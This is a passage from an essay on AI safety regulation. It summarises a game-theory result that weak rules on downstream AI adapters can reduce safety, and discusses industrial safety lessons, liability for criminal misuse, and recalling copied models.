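*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, uses a mathematical model to show that a rule can make AI less safe if it is too weak and applies to the wrong company. In the model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system with some level of safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medicine, and can improve both. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with safety as well as performance.

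A simplified version leaves out performance. Suppose each company earns $4 million for every point of safety in the final product, and adding *n* points costs a company *n*² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds two points.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | $12 million | $12 million |
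| Specialist must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | $14 million | $1.75 million |
| Developer must reach 4, specialist 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | $16 million | $16 million |

A minimum safety score of 3.5 makes a product that already scores 4 less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it stops spending on safety, and the specialist does just enough to comply. Strong requirements on both companies make the product safer and the companies richer, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

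The result holds only if customers are willing to pay for safety, the regulator enforces the standard perfectly, and the specialist can make up for what the developer leaves out. The last condition is doubtful for catastrophic risks, because a hospital software company probably can't remove a frontier model's ability to design a weapon. The simplified version also leaves out competition between developers and harm to outsiders, so it doesn't show how often real rules would backfire. The result is still a good reason to be wary of regulating only the companies that use AI. The June discussion draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how models are built, while letting states regulate how people use them. It would also have put federal duties on large developers, and those duties would have had to be strong enough to avoid the problem.

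### How far the lessons from industry apply

Regulators can count oil well blowouts and mining deaths, but there has been no AI catastrophe to count. This weakens every tool that requires pricing the risk, including insurance premiums and Weil's punitive damages. Audits and fines for missing precautions are less affected, because an inspector can check whether a filter is on without knowing the odds of a disaster. Accident statistics were not always helpful in industry either. BP's injury rate at Texas City, for example, was a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. A more useful lesson from industry is to study near misses, and AI developers already have dozens to examine.

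Weil argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably do what people intend. Copying a detailed nuclear rulebook would therefore achieve little. But if anything, uncertainty about which precautions are enough strengthens the case for an inspector who can refuse permission to operate.

In most industrial disasters, the company's own equipment caused the damage. With AI, a criminal may use the developer's model to cause it, which makes it harder to hold the developer liable and means that more people can take useful precautions. A hospital can update its software, for instance, but might have less reason to if the developer had to pay for every attack. A court could preserve that incentive by reducing the award when a victim had been careless.

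Gun makers face the same question about criminal users, and in 2005 Congress largely protected them from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Weil thinks AI is different because developers can build safeguards against misuse, while nobody can make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder. His distinction is convincing for instructions on making a biological weapon, which very few users need. It is weaker for hacking, because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software.

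AI models also differ from refineries in that they can be copied. A fault in a model exists in every copy, so one mistake can cause accidents in many places at once. If the developer runs all the copies on its own computers, it can correct them or switch them off faster than Boeing could ground its planes, and a stop order can work well even after release. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, or someone has stolen it, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator would therefore have to act before publication or theft, by requiring audits and security checks before release.
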